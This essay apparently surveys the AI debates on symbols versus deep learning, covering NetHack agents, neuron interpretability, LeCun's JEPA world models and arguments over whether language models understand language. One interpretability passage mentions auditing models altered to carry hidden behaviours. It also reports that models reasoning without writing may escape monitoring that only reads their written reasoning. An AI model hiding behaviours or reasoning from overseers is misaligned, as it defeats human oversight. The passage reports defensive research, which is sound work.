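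By 2015 Hinton was comparing symbols to the aether, which implies that theorists had invented symbols to explain thought and could do without them. Marcus, who spoke at the same workshop, thought the proposal Hinton made at the end of his talk looked like a stack built from a neural network. A stack is a standard structure in symbolic programming that returns the most recently stored item first. If Marcus was right, Hinton was rejecting rules that programmers write but not the operations those rules perform. Pinker and Prince had allowed for this possibility in 1988, when they said that networks might turn out to be the hardware that runs the mind's rules.

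Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton made a similar case in a 2015 review of deep learning for the journal *Nature*. In Marcus's account, they ended by calling for rule-based symbol manipulation to be replaced outright by operations on large vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Hinton later told European Union leaders that further investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", like investing in petrol engines in the age of electric cars. Marcus said he knew of no detailed argument from Hinton for this view. Bengio moved some way towards Marcus's position and, according to Marcus, acknowledged that generalising beyond the training data was a serious problem for current networks.

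In his reply, Nando de Freitas held that large networks create and use symbols without difficulty, whereas Hinton thought that AI could do without them. De Freitas could therefore accept that intelligence needs symbols and still deny that designers have to supply them. Marcus's arguments are weaker against this position than against Hinton's, since a network that learned to use rules over variables would have the advantages Marcus described. Experiments would have to show whether networks could learn this.

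### AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2

Marcus pointed to two of DeepMind's greatest successes as evidence that hybrids work. One was AlphaGo, which defeated a leading professional Go player in 2016. AlphaGo explores a tree of possible moves and replies, using neural networks to identify which moves are worth exploring and to estimate who is winning. Tree search is a symbolic method from the 1950s, and Marcus argued that neither search nor deep learning alone would have been enough for Go.

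This description is accurate, since the search applies exact rules to explicit board positions. But Sutton counts search as a general method, so he sees Go as another instance of the bitter lesson. Marcus classifies a program by the kinds of operation it uses, while Sutton classifies it by how much of its skill came from people.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, is a more doubtful example of a hybrid. Marcus called it one because its designers had carefully constructed a way to represent the protein's structure, and he repeated the claim to Hoffmann after its developers had won a Nobel Prize for it. But a neural network trained on known proteins makes the prediction, and much of the built-in knowledge is in how the network's layers handle geometry. For example, they account for the fact that rotating a molecule does not change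 its shape.

Those who call AlphaFold 2 deep learning can argue that such choices are an ordinary part of designing a network. Image-recognition networks also have a built-in assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. If this made them hybrids, nearly all neural networks would be hybrids, and Marcus's criticism of pure deep learning would apply to almost none of them. AlphaFold 2 is better evidence that specialist knowledge can still improve a network's design. It is similarly hard to define whether language models that use calculators and other tools are hybrids.

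### NetHack

Marcus's most direct comparison of the two methods came from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game displayed in text characters. The player must descend through about 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor, and escape with it. The game contains hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. If the character dies, the player must start again in a newly generated dungeon. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and even human players often depend on guides.

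In a 2021 competition to play the computer game NetHack, teams entered either trained neural networks or hand-written symbolic programs. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) reported in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that symbolic programs took the first three places. The best had a median score almost three times that of the best neural entry. But no program came close to winning the game. The best program's median score of 5,300 was only just above beginner level, while human games that end in victory score about 7 million on average.

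The winner, AutoAscend, had a set of strategies that could interrupt one another. If it detected a monster while exploring, it switched to combat, and if its health fell too low, it switched to emergency healing. In combat it scored each of 34 possible actions and chose the one with the highest score. When hungry, it ate fresh, safe corpses first and then its rations, and it prayed only when it was fainting and had not prayed in the last 500 turns.

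Marcus suspected that symbolic programs had won because every dungeon is new, so a player has to understand the abstract relations between things rather than rely on memorised moves. Hambro and colleagues gave a more practical explanation. The people who wrote the symbolic programs could build in their own knowledge of the game, including long-term plans such as finding a particular town. The neural programs learned by reinforcement with few rewards, and nobody had a good way to give them the advice in the players' guides. If this explanation is right, the contest compared human expertise with learning almost from scratch, so it was a poor test of whether networks can handle new situations.

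The example was also awkward for an advocate of hybrids, because the best "neural" entry was itself a hybrid, and AutoAscend, which had no neural network, beat it easily. The hybrid, from Team RAPH, used hand-written rules to decide what to do and a trained network only for fighting.

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) trained neural networks on recordings of games played by the symbolic program AutoAscend. Their best network beat earlier purely neural ones by 127 percent when it learned from recordings alone, and by 25 percent when it could also practise. It still fell short of the best symbolic programs, and they concluded that scaling alone would not close the gap.

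*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the language model GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. Astra wrote the whole harness, the software that connects a model to a game, although in January Kenny had believed that a model would need one carefully made by hand. Astra used code for tedious tasks, kept its notes in files, and could consult the game's source code.

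The win was narrower than it sounds. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) pointed out in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that AI models and hand-written bots had both won with lucky dungeons and characters suited to beginners. Their company, Antithesis, sells software testing. Its rival system, which combines search with AI agents, finds a winning path in nearly 80 percent of dungeons within five minutes. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that coding agents also did better at NetHack when they had an external log of their earlier play.

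A team of Google's Gemini 4 Argon agents did something similar in Minecraft, a game of exploring and building. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents the single goal of defeating the game's final enemy, a dragon. The agents divided the work among themselves and wrote and corrected 2,783 programs. They succeeded after 27 hours and 605 deaths, and the researchers never had to intervene.

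These programs manipulate symbols in Marcus's strict sense, because they contain variables and their operations work on values that their author never saw. Networks wrote them, so de Freitas was right that large networks can create and use symbols. However, the programs were run by an ordinary interpreter, which follows explicit rules. The results therefore show that a network can keep track of variables well enough to produce and repair thousands of working programs, but not that it computes with variables internally.

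### How opaque networks remain

Interpretability research provides evidence about what happens inside neural networks, and also bears on Marcus's complaint that they are black boxes. An obvious approach is to study a network's individual units, or neurons, but for years this seemed hopeless because many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

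Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, rejected it in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata also describes neurons that grow by association. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

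Cammarata and his colleagues at the company Goodfire examined Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. They estimated that roughly 90 percent of these halves had one main job and about 7 percent had two related jobs, and they did not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis and accepts that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

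Other specialists were less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda also disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

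Later measurements support part of the claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step in a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Short written descriptions of neurons were enough to distinguish, with 95 percent accuracy, passages that would activate them from random text. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found across 23 models that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there is more to explain in each prediction even if every neuron is readable.

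In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron seems to have two unrelated functions when judged by what activates it, but it adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Facts usually involve many neurons, though these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

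A neuron that stands for "John" in any context is rather like a symbol. Marcus had already accepted that networks might have symbols in this sense, but he doubted that they process these symbols algebraically. Readable neurons do not settle that question, but they weaken his fourth reason, because researchers can now say something about why a network gave an answer.

It is uncertain how useful this is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its aim of explaining networks completely, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing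 it down, so reading their written reasoning may no longer be enough to catch problems. The team therefore wants better ways to monitor a model's internal activity.

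## The case for a different kind of deep learning

Some of the researchers who had helped create deep learning doubted that scaling would be enough, but they did not want hand-written symbols either. The most outspoken was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

LeCun gave his view on Twitter on 17 May 2022, three days after Nando de Freitas's thread. According to the text in the blog post *Human Level AI* (2022), he called scaling necessary but not sufficient, because "we are still missing some fundamental concepts". He thought some of these might be close, such as more general forms of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by predicting one part of it from another. But he said nobody knew how many concepts were missing, so nobody could predict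 when machines would reach "human level", a phrase he preferred to AGI.

Machines would have to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. They would also have to predict the effects of their own actions, cope with uncertainty, and break complex tasks into simpler ones. LeCun wanted to do all this with networks that learn by gradient descent, which ruled out the built-in symbols that Marcus recommended.

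The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* contrasted LeCun's thread with de Freitas's, but their views were closer than their slogans suggested. De Freitas had also listed unsolved problems, including the need for better memory. He expected to solve them by extending the methods behind language models to every kind of data, whereas LeCun thought predicting tokens was a poor way to learn about the physical world.

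### Learning to drive in 20 hours

LeCun's main argument rested on how little practice people and animals need to learn. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a February preview of his ideas, he noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. The best self-driving systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated practice trials, and they still drove less reliably than people.

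LeCun argued that the teenager already has a world model. Someone who has never driven on snow still knows that it is slippery and that a car going too fast will skid. A program that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to discover this. Babies seem to acquire such knowledge mostly by watching. They learn that hidden objects still exist and, by about nine months, that unsupported objects fall. He therefore wanted machines to learn mainly from observation and to need practice only for the last step.

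The driving example is good evidence that background knowledge reduces the practice people need, but it does not show where that knowledge comes from. A 16-year-old has had roughly 90,000 waking hours of experience, and also has a brain shaped by evolution. Marcus, who thinks people are born with much of their understanding of the world, could accept the example and draw a different conclusion. Language models also gain background knowledge without practice, from text. LeCun answered that much of common sense does not appear in any text.

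### Planning with a world model

The full proposal followed in June. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described an agent with six modules and acknowledged that almost all the ideas were already known:

- Perception turns signals from the sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from a possible action.
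- The cost module gives each state a number, which is higher for worse states. One part of it is fixed by design and covers things like damage or a low battery. The other part learns to predict future costs.
- The actor proposes actions.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, a(0), a(1) and so on. Starting from the current state, s(0), the world model predicts each state from the one before it, and the cost module adds up the costs:

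s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t))

F = C(s(1)) + C(s(2)) + … + C(s(T))

The actor then changes the proposed actions to reduce the total, F. It can do this by gradient descent, adjusting the actions instead of the network's weights. When the actor finds a sequence with a low F, the agent carries out only the first action or first few, observes the world again and makes a new plan.

Engineers have long used this method, known as model-predictive control, with equations they write themselves. LeCun's agent would instead learn its world model and part of its cost function. Because planning this way is slow, a second network could learn to imitate the results, much as an experienced driver stops thinking about each movement.

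Gradient descent works best when a small change in an action makes a small change in the cost. A choice between turning left and right is discrete, so LeCun allowed for other methods, including tree search. Marcus counts tree search as symbolic, so by his definition LeCun's agent would sometimes be a hybrid. LeCun also left open whether his kind of planning could cover every form of human reasoning.

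The largest gap in LeCun's design was the configurator, which was supposed to divide a complex task into subgoals. He did not specify how it would do this, and he called it the most mysterious part.

### The car at the fork

LeCun considered building a world model the main obstacle to progress in AI. Suppose a network watches a video of a car approaching a fork in the road and has to predict the next few seconds. If it must predict every pixel, it has to work out how each leaf on the roadside trees will move, which is impossible and irrelevant. It also can't know which way the car will turn, so a network trained to keep its average pixel error low will tend to blend the two outcomes into a blur.

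Language models avoid this problem because they choose from a finite vocabulary, whereas nobody can list every possible next frame of a video.

LeCun's solution was the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, an encoder, converts the video before the fork (x) into a short list of numbers, s_x, which might represent the car's position, direction and speed. Another encoder does the same for the video after the fork (y), giving s_y. A third network, the predictor, tries to predict s_y from s_x. It also receives an extra variable, z, for whatever the first video leaves undecided. In this case z could be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. The prediction error is

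E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures how far apart two lists of numbers are. If the car went left, z = 0 gives the smaller error. The leaves no longer matter, because the encoders can leave them out.

This freedom to leave things out creates a problem that researchers call collapse. The encoders could produce the same numbers for every video, and the predictor would always be right without learning anything. LeCun therefore wanted training to keep as much information as possible in s_x and s_y while making s_y easy to predict. One method, VICReg, requires each number in the list to vary between videos and penalizes overlap in the information they carry. Training must also limit the information in z, or the predictor could copy the answer from it.

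LeCun hoped to stack several JEPAs. The lowest would predict a car's path over the next few seconds. A higher one would ignore traffic lights and other cars and predict roughly when the driver would arrive. An agent could then plan a journey first and the turns of the steering wheel later. In 2022 he did not know whether anyone could train such a stack from video.

### Symbols and the limits of language

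LeCun also wrote two essays for the magazine Noema with Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI at New York University. In the first, *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (June 2022), they agreed with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols and that scaling alone will not produce it, but disagreed with him about whether designers have to build that ability in.

They traced the dispute to psychology. Marcus belongs to a tradition which holds that people are born able to manipulate symbols, and that language and much of common sense depend on this ability. The rival view is that symbols are mostly a cultural invention, and that people first used words, maps and rituals to coordinate with each other and only later learned to calculate and talk silently in their heads. If that is right, a network could also learn to use symbols from examples. A hand-built symbolic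 module would be a bottleneck, and gradient descent could not train through it because its operations do not change gradually.

Browning and LeCun still thought that research on hybrids should continue. Marcus found this contradictory in his reply in Noema, *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He suspected that they did not count a model as a hybrid if it had learned its symbols, and objected that how a system arises is a separate question from whether it is a hybrid. He has a point, since if a network learned to carry out symbolic operations, Marcus would be right that intelligence needs them and LeCun would be right that they can be learned.

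*AI and the limits of language*, the second essay, by Browning and LeCun, appeared in August and argued that language conveys only a small part of what people know. Language is poor at describing irregular shapes or the movements needed for surfing, and even a simple sentence such as "the box was in the pen" is ambiguous without some knowledge of boxes and pens. They compared language models to students who have picked up a subject's jargon but can't do the laboratory work. A system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, they wrote, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Unlike Marcus, who thought that language models lacked proper symbols, they thought the models lacked knowledge that symbols don't convey.

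### Bengio and deliberate reasoning

Yoshua Bengio wanted to extend deep learning to deliberate thought. He used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and conscious. Bengio thought that deep learning was already good at System 1 tasks, such as recognising a face. LeCun likewise compared his agent's fast reactions to System 1 and its slow planning to System 2.

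Bengio developed the idea with Anirudh Goyal in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, a paper first circulated in 2020. They proposed dividing a network into specialised modules that share information through a narrow channel, so that only a few items are active at once, as in conscious thought. The network's knowledge would consist of small, reusable pieces, each relating a few high-level variables, such as an object and its position. When a person puts on sunglasses, almost everything they see changes because one fact about the situation has changed. A network that represented that fact separately would have to change very little to adapt.

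Bengio was closer to Marcus than LeCun was, since Bengio and Marcus both wanted variables that a system can recombine in unfamiliar situations. But Bengio wanted networks to learn the variables and the relations between them, and he did not propose attaching a conventional symbolic program. Later language models, called reasoning models, can work through a problem step by step without most of the structure he had in mind.

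### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

The most thorough published test of LeCun's proposal came from his own group at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the representation of those parts. More video, a larger network and longer training each improved the results, which fits LeCun's view that scaling is necessary.

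Next, they trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, so that it learned how each movement changes the scene. They then tested the system in two laboratories that were not in its training data. Given a photograph of the desired result, it tried out 800 possible movements in its world model and kept those whose predicted outcomes were closest to the photograph. It refined the choice ten times before the arm moved. The comparison system, Octo, had learned by imitating demonstrations. With ten attempts at each task in each laboratory, the average success rates were:

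| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at only grasping one, so the individual figures are not very precise, but the large differences are more convincing. Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's claim that abstract predictions are better for planning, although Cosmos could consider only a tenth as many movements.

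V-JEPA 2 still lacked much of the 2022 design. For the pick-and-place task, people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, work LeCun had assigned to the configurator. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. The model makes a single prediction and has no equivalent of z to distinguish the left branch from the right. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a JEPA that can represent several possible futures, but its developers have tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

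V-JEPA 2 also needs more experience than a person does to learn. It needed few hours of robot video, but it had first been trained on more than ten times as many hours of video as a 16-year-old has been awake.

Other researchers have tested video models with a method from infant psychology. They show a model pairs of videos that differ in one event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen reappears, and check whether the model can tell the possible event from the impossible one. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) found that this ability can come from watching ordinary video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, questions whether video is enough.

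Newer JEPAs are faster but only slightly more successful. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports that its new model succeeded at 75.8 percent of planning tasks, compared with 71.2 percent for V-JEPA 2, and planned more than five times as fast.

### LeCun's company and the progress of language models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. The company's progress is hard to judge. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, names AMI Labs as an example of the field's secrecy.

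Language models have done several things that LeCun said they could not do. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object that moves when you push the table it sits on. He believed that no text explained this, so even a vastly larger GPT would never learn it. Later chat models answered correctly when asked what would happen to the object. They may have learned this from many indirect descriptions, which would fit Gwern's argument about text prediction.

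His position paper called it essentially impossible to give such models a goal while they are in use, but the Gemini agents that beat Minecraft received that kind of goal. The second Noema essay put a language model's memory at about a paragraph. That was already doubtful, since GPT-3 could take in about 1,500 words at once. The essay also said a model could explain long division but not do it, a claim that looks dated after the 2025 Olympiad result.

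LeCun can reply that today's leading models also learn from images and by reinforcement, so they do not test his prediction about models trained only on language. This reply defends the prediction as he worded it, but it weakens the case for starting again, because developers added images and reinforcement learning to language models without abandoning token prediction. The published JEPA results, on recognising actions in video and moving objects with a robot arm, cover a much narrower range of tasks than language models can now do.

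LeCun's case is still strongest on the physical world. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, describes a 2024 experiment with a language model trained on directions for New York taxi journeys. The model produced sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests it had no reliable map of the city. The article also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that "world model" has a clear meaning and says nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would lead to general intelligence.

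Robotics researchers have begun to combine the two approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes robot controllers that take in images and verbal instructions and use a JEPA to interpret what the camera sees. The paper's own design adds symbols to a JEPA predictor, which is much closer to what Marcus wanted than to LeCun's original plan.

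## Whether language models understand language

Browning and LeCun thought that language conveys too little about the world for a machine to become intelligent by reading. Some linguists raised a more basic objection, that a language model does not understand even what it reads. People who say this may mean that models cannot learn meaning from text alone, that models have statistics about words instead of a world model, or that models have no experience, since a program has never felt cold or tasted a coconut.

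The claim about experience is the least relevant to AGI, which is defined by what a system can do. A mouse presumably feels hunger and pain without having anything like general intelligence, and a machine might do all of a person's intellectual work without feeling anything. A lack of experience would limit what a machine can do only if it left the machine without some knowledge, and in that case the dispute is about the machine's world model.

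### The octopus test

The best-known argument about meaning is older than the debate of 2022. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University were responding to claims that GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google language model, "understood" text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, began by separating form from meaning. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language:

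M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined understanding as recovering a speaker's communicative intent from an expression. Someone who hears "Open the window!", for example, has to work out which window the speaker means and what the speaker wants done to it. They argued that a language model can't learn which intents a speaker can use each expression to evoke, because its training text contains expressions but no intents. More text would not help, because it would only add expressions.

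They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies, but has never seen anything on the islands. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O handles small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. O cannot help, because the answer depends on what sticks and bears are like. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same problem,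 it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller made the same point with two examples besides the octopus. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, without information about what any of them does when it runs, and then has to give a program's output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agreed that both tests are unfair, and they wanted readers to notice that this is because the training data lacks the necessary information.

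The argument depends heavily on its definition of meaning. If meaning is a link between language and something outside it, a system that has only language lacks meaning, however well it performs. But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep finding new things to say and O would need to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. Gwern's account of text prediction suggests that modelling what people are talking about may be easier for a network than storing their replies.

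Bender and Koller also considered programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without any examples of translations. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested it would instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If that reply is allowed, it is hard to see how success at any language task could count against their conclusion.

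Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn some meaning if it trained on more than text alone, such as text paired with photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. They even allowed for this with Java code, if programmers equipped the model to recognise the tests in the code that pair inputs with correct outputs. Today's leading chat models train on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so by Bender and Koller's account the octopus argument no longer fully applies to these models.

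### Stochastic parrots

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", which became famous. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the paper described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The paper was mainly about the harm that ever larger models could do, for example by repeating prejudices in their training text.

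They also explained why people might think otherwise, writing that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". People understand each other partly by guessing what the other person knows and intends, even when reading something by a stranger. Readers make the same guesses about fluent text from a machine, and so attribute to the machine an intention it never had.

This explains how a machine without understanding could fool people, as the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. It does not show that any particular machine lacks understanding, because readers would interpret the text in the same way if the machine understood it. To argue that language models lack understanding, Bender, Gebru and colleagues relied on the octopus argument and on experiments with earlier models. One of these models, BERT, had come close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then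 discovered that words such as "not" helped to give away the answers, and when they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance. The experiment is good evidence that BERT had found a shortcut on that test, but much weaker evidence about later models and other tests.

In April 2022 the New York Times Magazine published a long article on GPT-3 by the science writer Steven Johnson, titled "A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?" (Wladawsky-Berger, 2022). Bender replied online with "Resist the Urge to be Impressed". Her advice follows from the parrots paper, because if readers supply most of the sense they find in a machine's text, their admiration is poor evidence about the machine.

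Bender restated both arguments in a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, and gave an example of how much meaning lies outside the words. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks whether it is raining. The other says yes. The first concludes that the other recommends an umbrella, and the other objects, "I didn't say that." Both know what every word means, yet they disagree about what the answer committed the speaker to. The example shows how much a listener has to infer, but it is itself a short text that readers can follow without having met either speaker. It is therefore doubtful that this kind of meaning is out of reach for a system that learns by reading.

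### Meaning as relations between concepts

The most direct reply to the octopus thought experiment appeared in August 2022. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Felix Hill, who worked at DeepMind, rejected the assumption that a word gets its meaning from reference, the link between the word and a thing (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022). People understand the word "justice" although nobody can point to justice, and they understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such instrument exists. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but for a long time people thought they were two different things.

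They argued that the same is true of ordinary objects. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of printed paper, but they would accept stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, or an electronic tag inside the envelope. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance. They all count as stamps because they have the same role: a person pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept of a stamp therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and changes when any of them changes. When credit cards appeared, for example, everyone knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

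Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. A standard example is the equation f = m · a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them individually. Most people who use it could not say what a force ultimately is, but their thoughts about force still have meaning.

If the theory is right, nobody can tell from a model's training data or design whether it has meanings, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill cited studies in which a model trained only on text had arranged colour words in much the same way as the colours themselves are related. Given a few examples that paired words with real colours, larger models could match the remaining words to their colours. This suggests that O might need only a few glimpses of the islands to work out what many of the words refer to.

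Both sides compared text to a projection, such as a shadow. Bender and Koller called the messages on the cable a projection of people's intentions and thought it hopeless to recover the intentions from them. Piantadosi and Hill answered that a projection can preserve a surprising amount. They cited a 1980 result in physics showing that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the behaviour of a system with several. A record of a pendulum's position, for example, also reveals its speed. In the same way, they argued, text holds clues to human concepts because people's concepts shape what they write.

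Piantadosi and Hill did not claim that the models of 2022 had the same concepts as people. They agreed that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like, much as people lacked part of the concept of water before they knew it was H₂O. On this view meaning comes in degrees, and images or physical experience would add to it. Their criticism of the octopus argument is strong, because Bender and Koller assumed without argument that meaning requires reference. Piantadosi and Hill's own case that the models capture some meaning is weaker, because it rests partly on the models' success at language tasks, and experiments with BERT had shown that such success could come from shortcuts.

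Another reply, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), is that language models may inherit reference from the community whose writing they learned from. In the same way, people can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which others have. Whether a program can belong to such a community is as hard to settle as the original question.

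### Behaviour as the only test

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, thought the sceptics were asking for something nobody could observe. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he wrote that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". A teacher finds out whether a pupil understands fractions by asking questions, and cannot observe the understanding itself. If a machine answers as well as the pupil, and no further question would reveal a difference, then the claim that the machine does not really understand makes no testable prediction.

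The classic objection is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, which Bender and Koller also used. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. The answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, but Searle held that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that the question is whether the whole system, including the books, understands Chinese, and that intuitions about a library that could answer any question are weak evidence.

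Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute raised a more practical objection in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), pointing out that a test that works for people may not work for machines. A person cannot memorise billions of statistical regularities, so one who does well on a reading test has probably understood the passages, whereas a language model may have found regularities that the test's designers never noticed. This is a reason to distrust particular tests, but better ones may be possible. Later successes at unfamiliar games and new competition mathematics are harder to explain by the kind of shortcuts BERT used.

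Agüera y Arcas also compared language models to people who are deaf and blind. In the blog version of his essay, he cited Helen Keller as evidence that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. In her 2026 lecture, Bender condemned this comparison as dehumanising because it likens disabled people to something that is plainly not human. Her objection is moral and does not settle whether a missing sense prevents learning. But Keller had touch and other people to teach her, so her case cannot show that text alone is enough for forming concepts.

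### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky was more interested in whether language models explained anything than in what they understood. In 2022 he argued that we can learn nothing about human language from systems like GPT-3, because they work equally well on "impossible" languages, which no child could learn naturally. One such language might form the negative by inserting a word a fixed number of places after the verb. Human languages do not seem to use rules that count words. In Chomsky's view, a theory of language ought to explain why children readily learn some systems and not others, and a network that learns both equally well cannot explain the difference.

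Julie Kallini and colleagues tested his premise in 2024. They trained networks with GPT-2's design on English and on altered versions of it, some with shuffled words and some with endings placed by counting words. The networks learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions, so they do not work equally well on everything. The result is weaker evidence about people, because the same language could be difficult for a network and a child for different reasons.

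Chomsky's objection concerns the study of the human mind. Even if it is right, an AI system could work well without explaining how people think. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker separated the question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from the question of how to build better AI.

### LaMDA

The claim about experience made front-page news in June 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced through conversations with LaMDA, the company's 137-billion-parameter conversational model, that it was sentient, meaning able to feel. He told The Washington Post that he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics if he had not known it was a computer program (Prater, 2022, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*).

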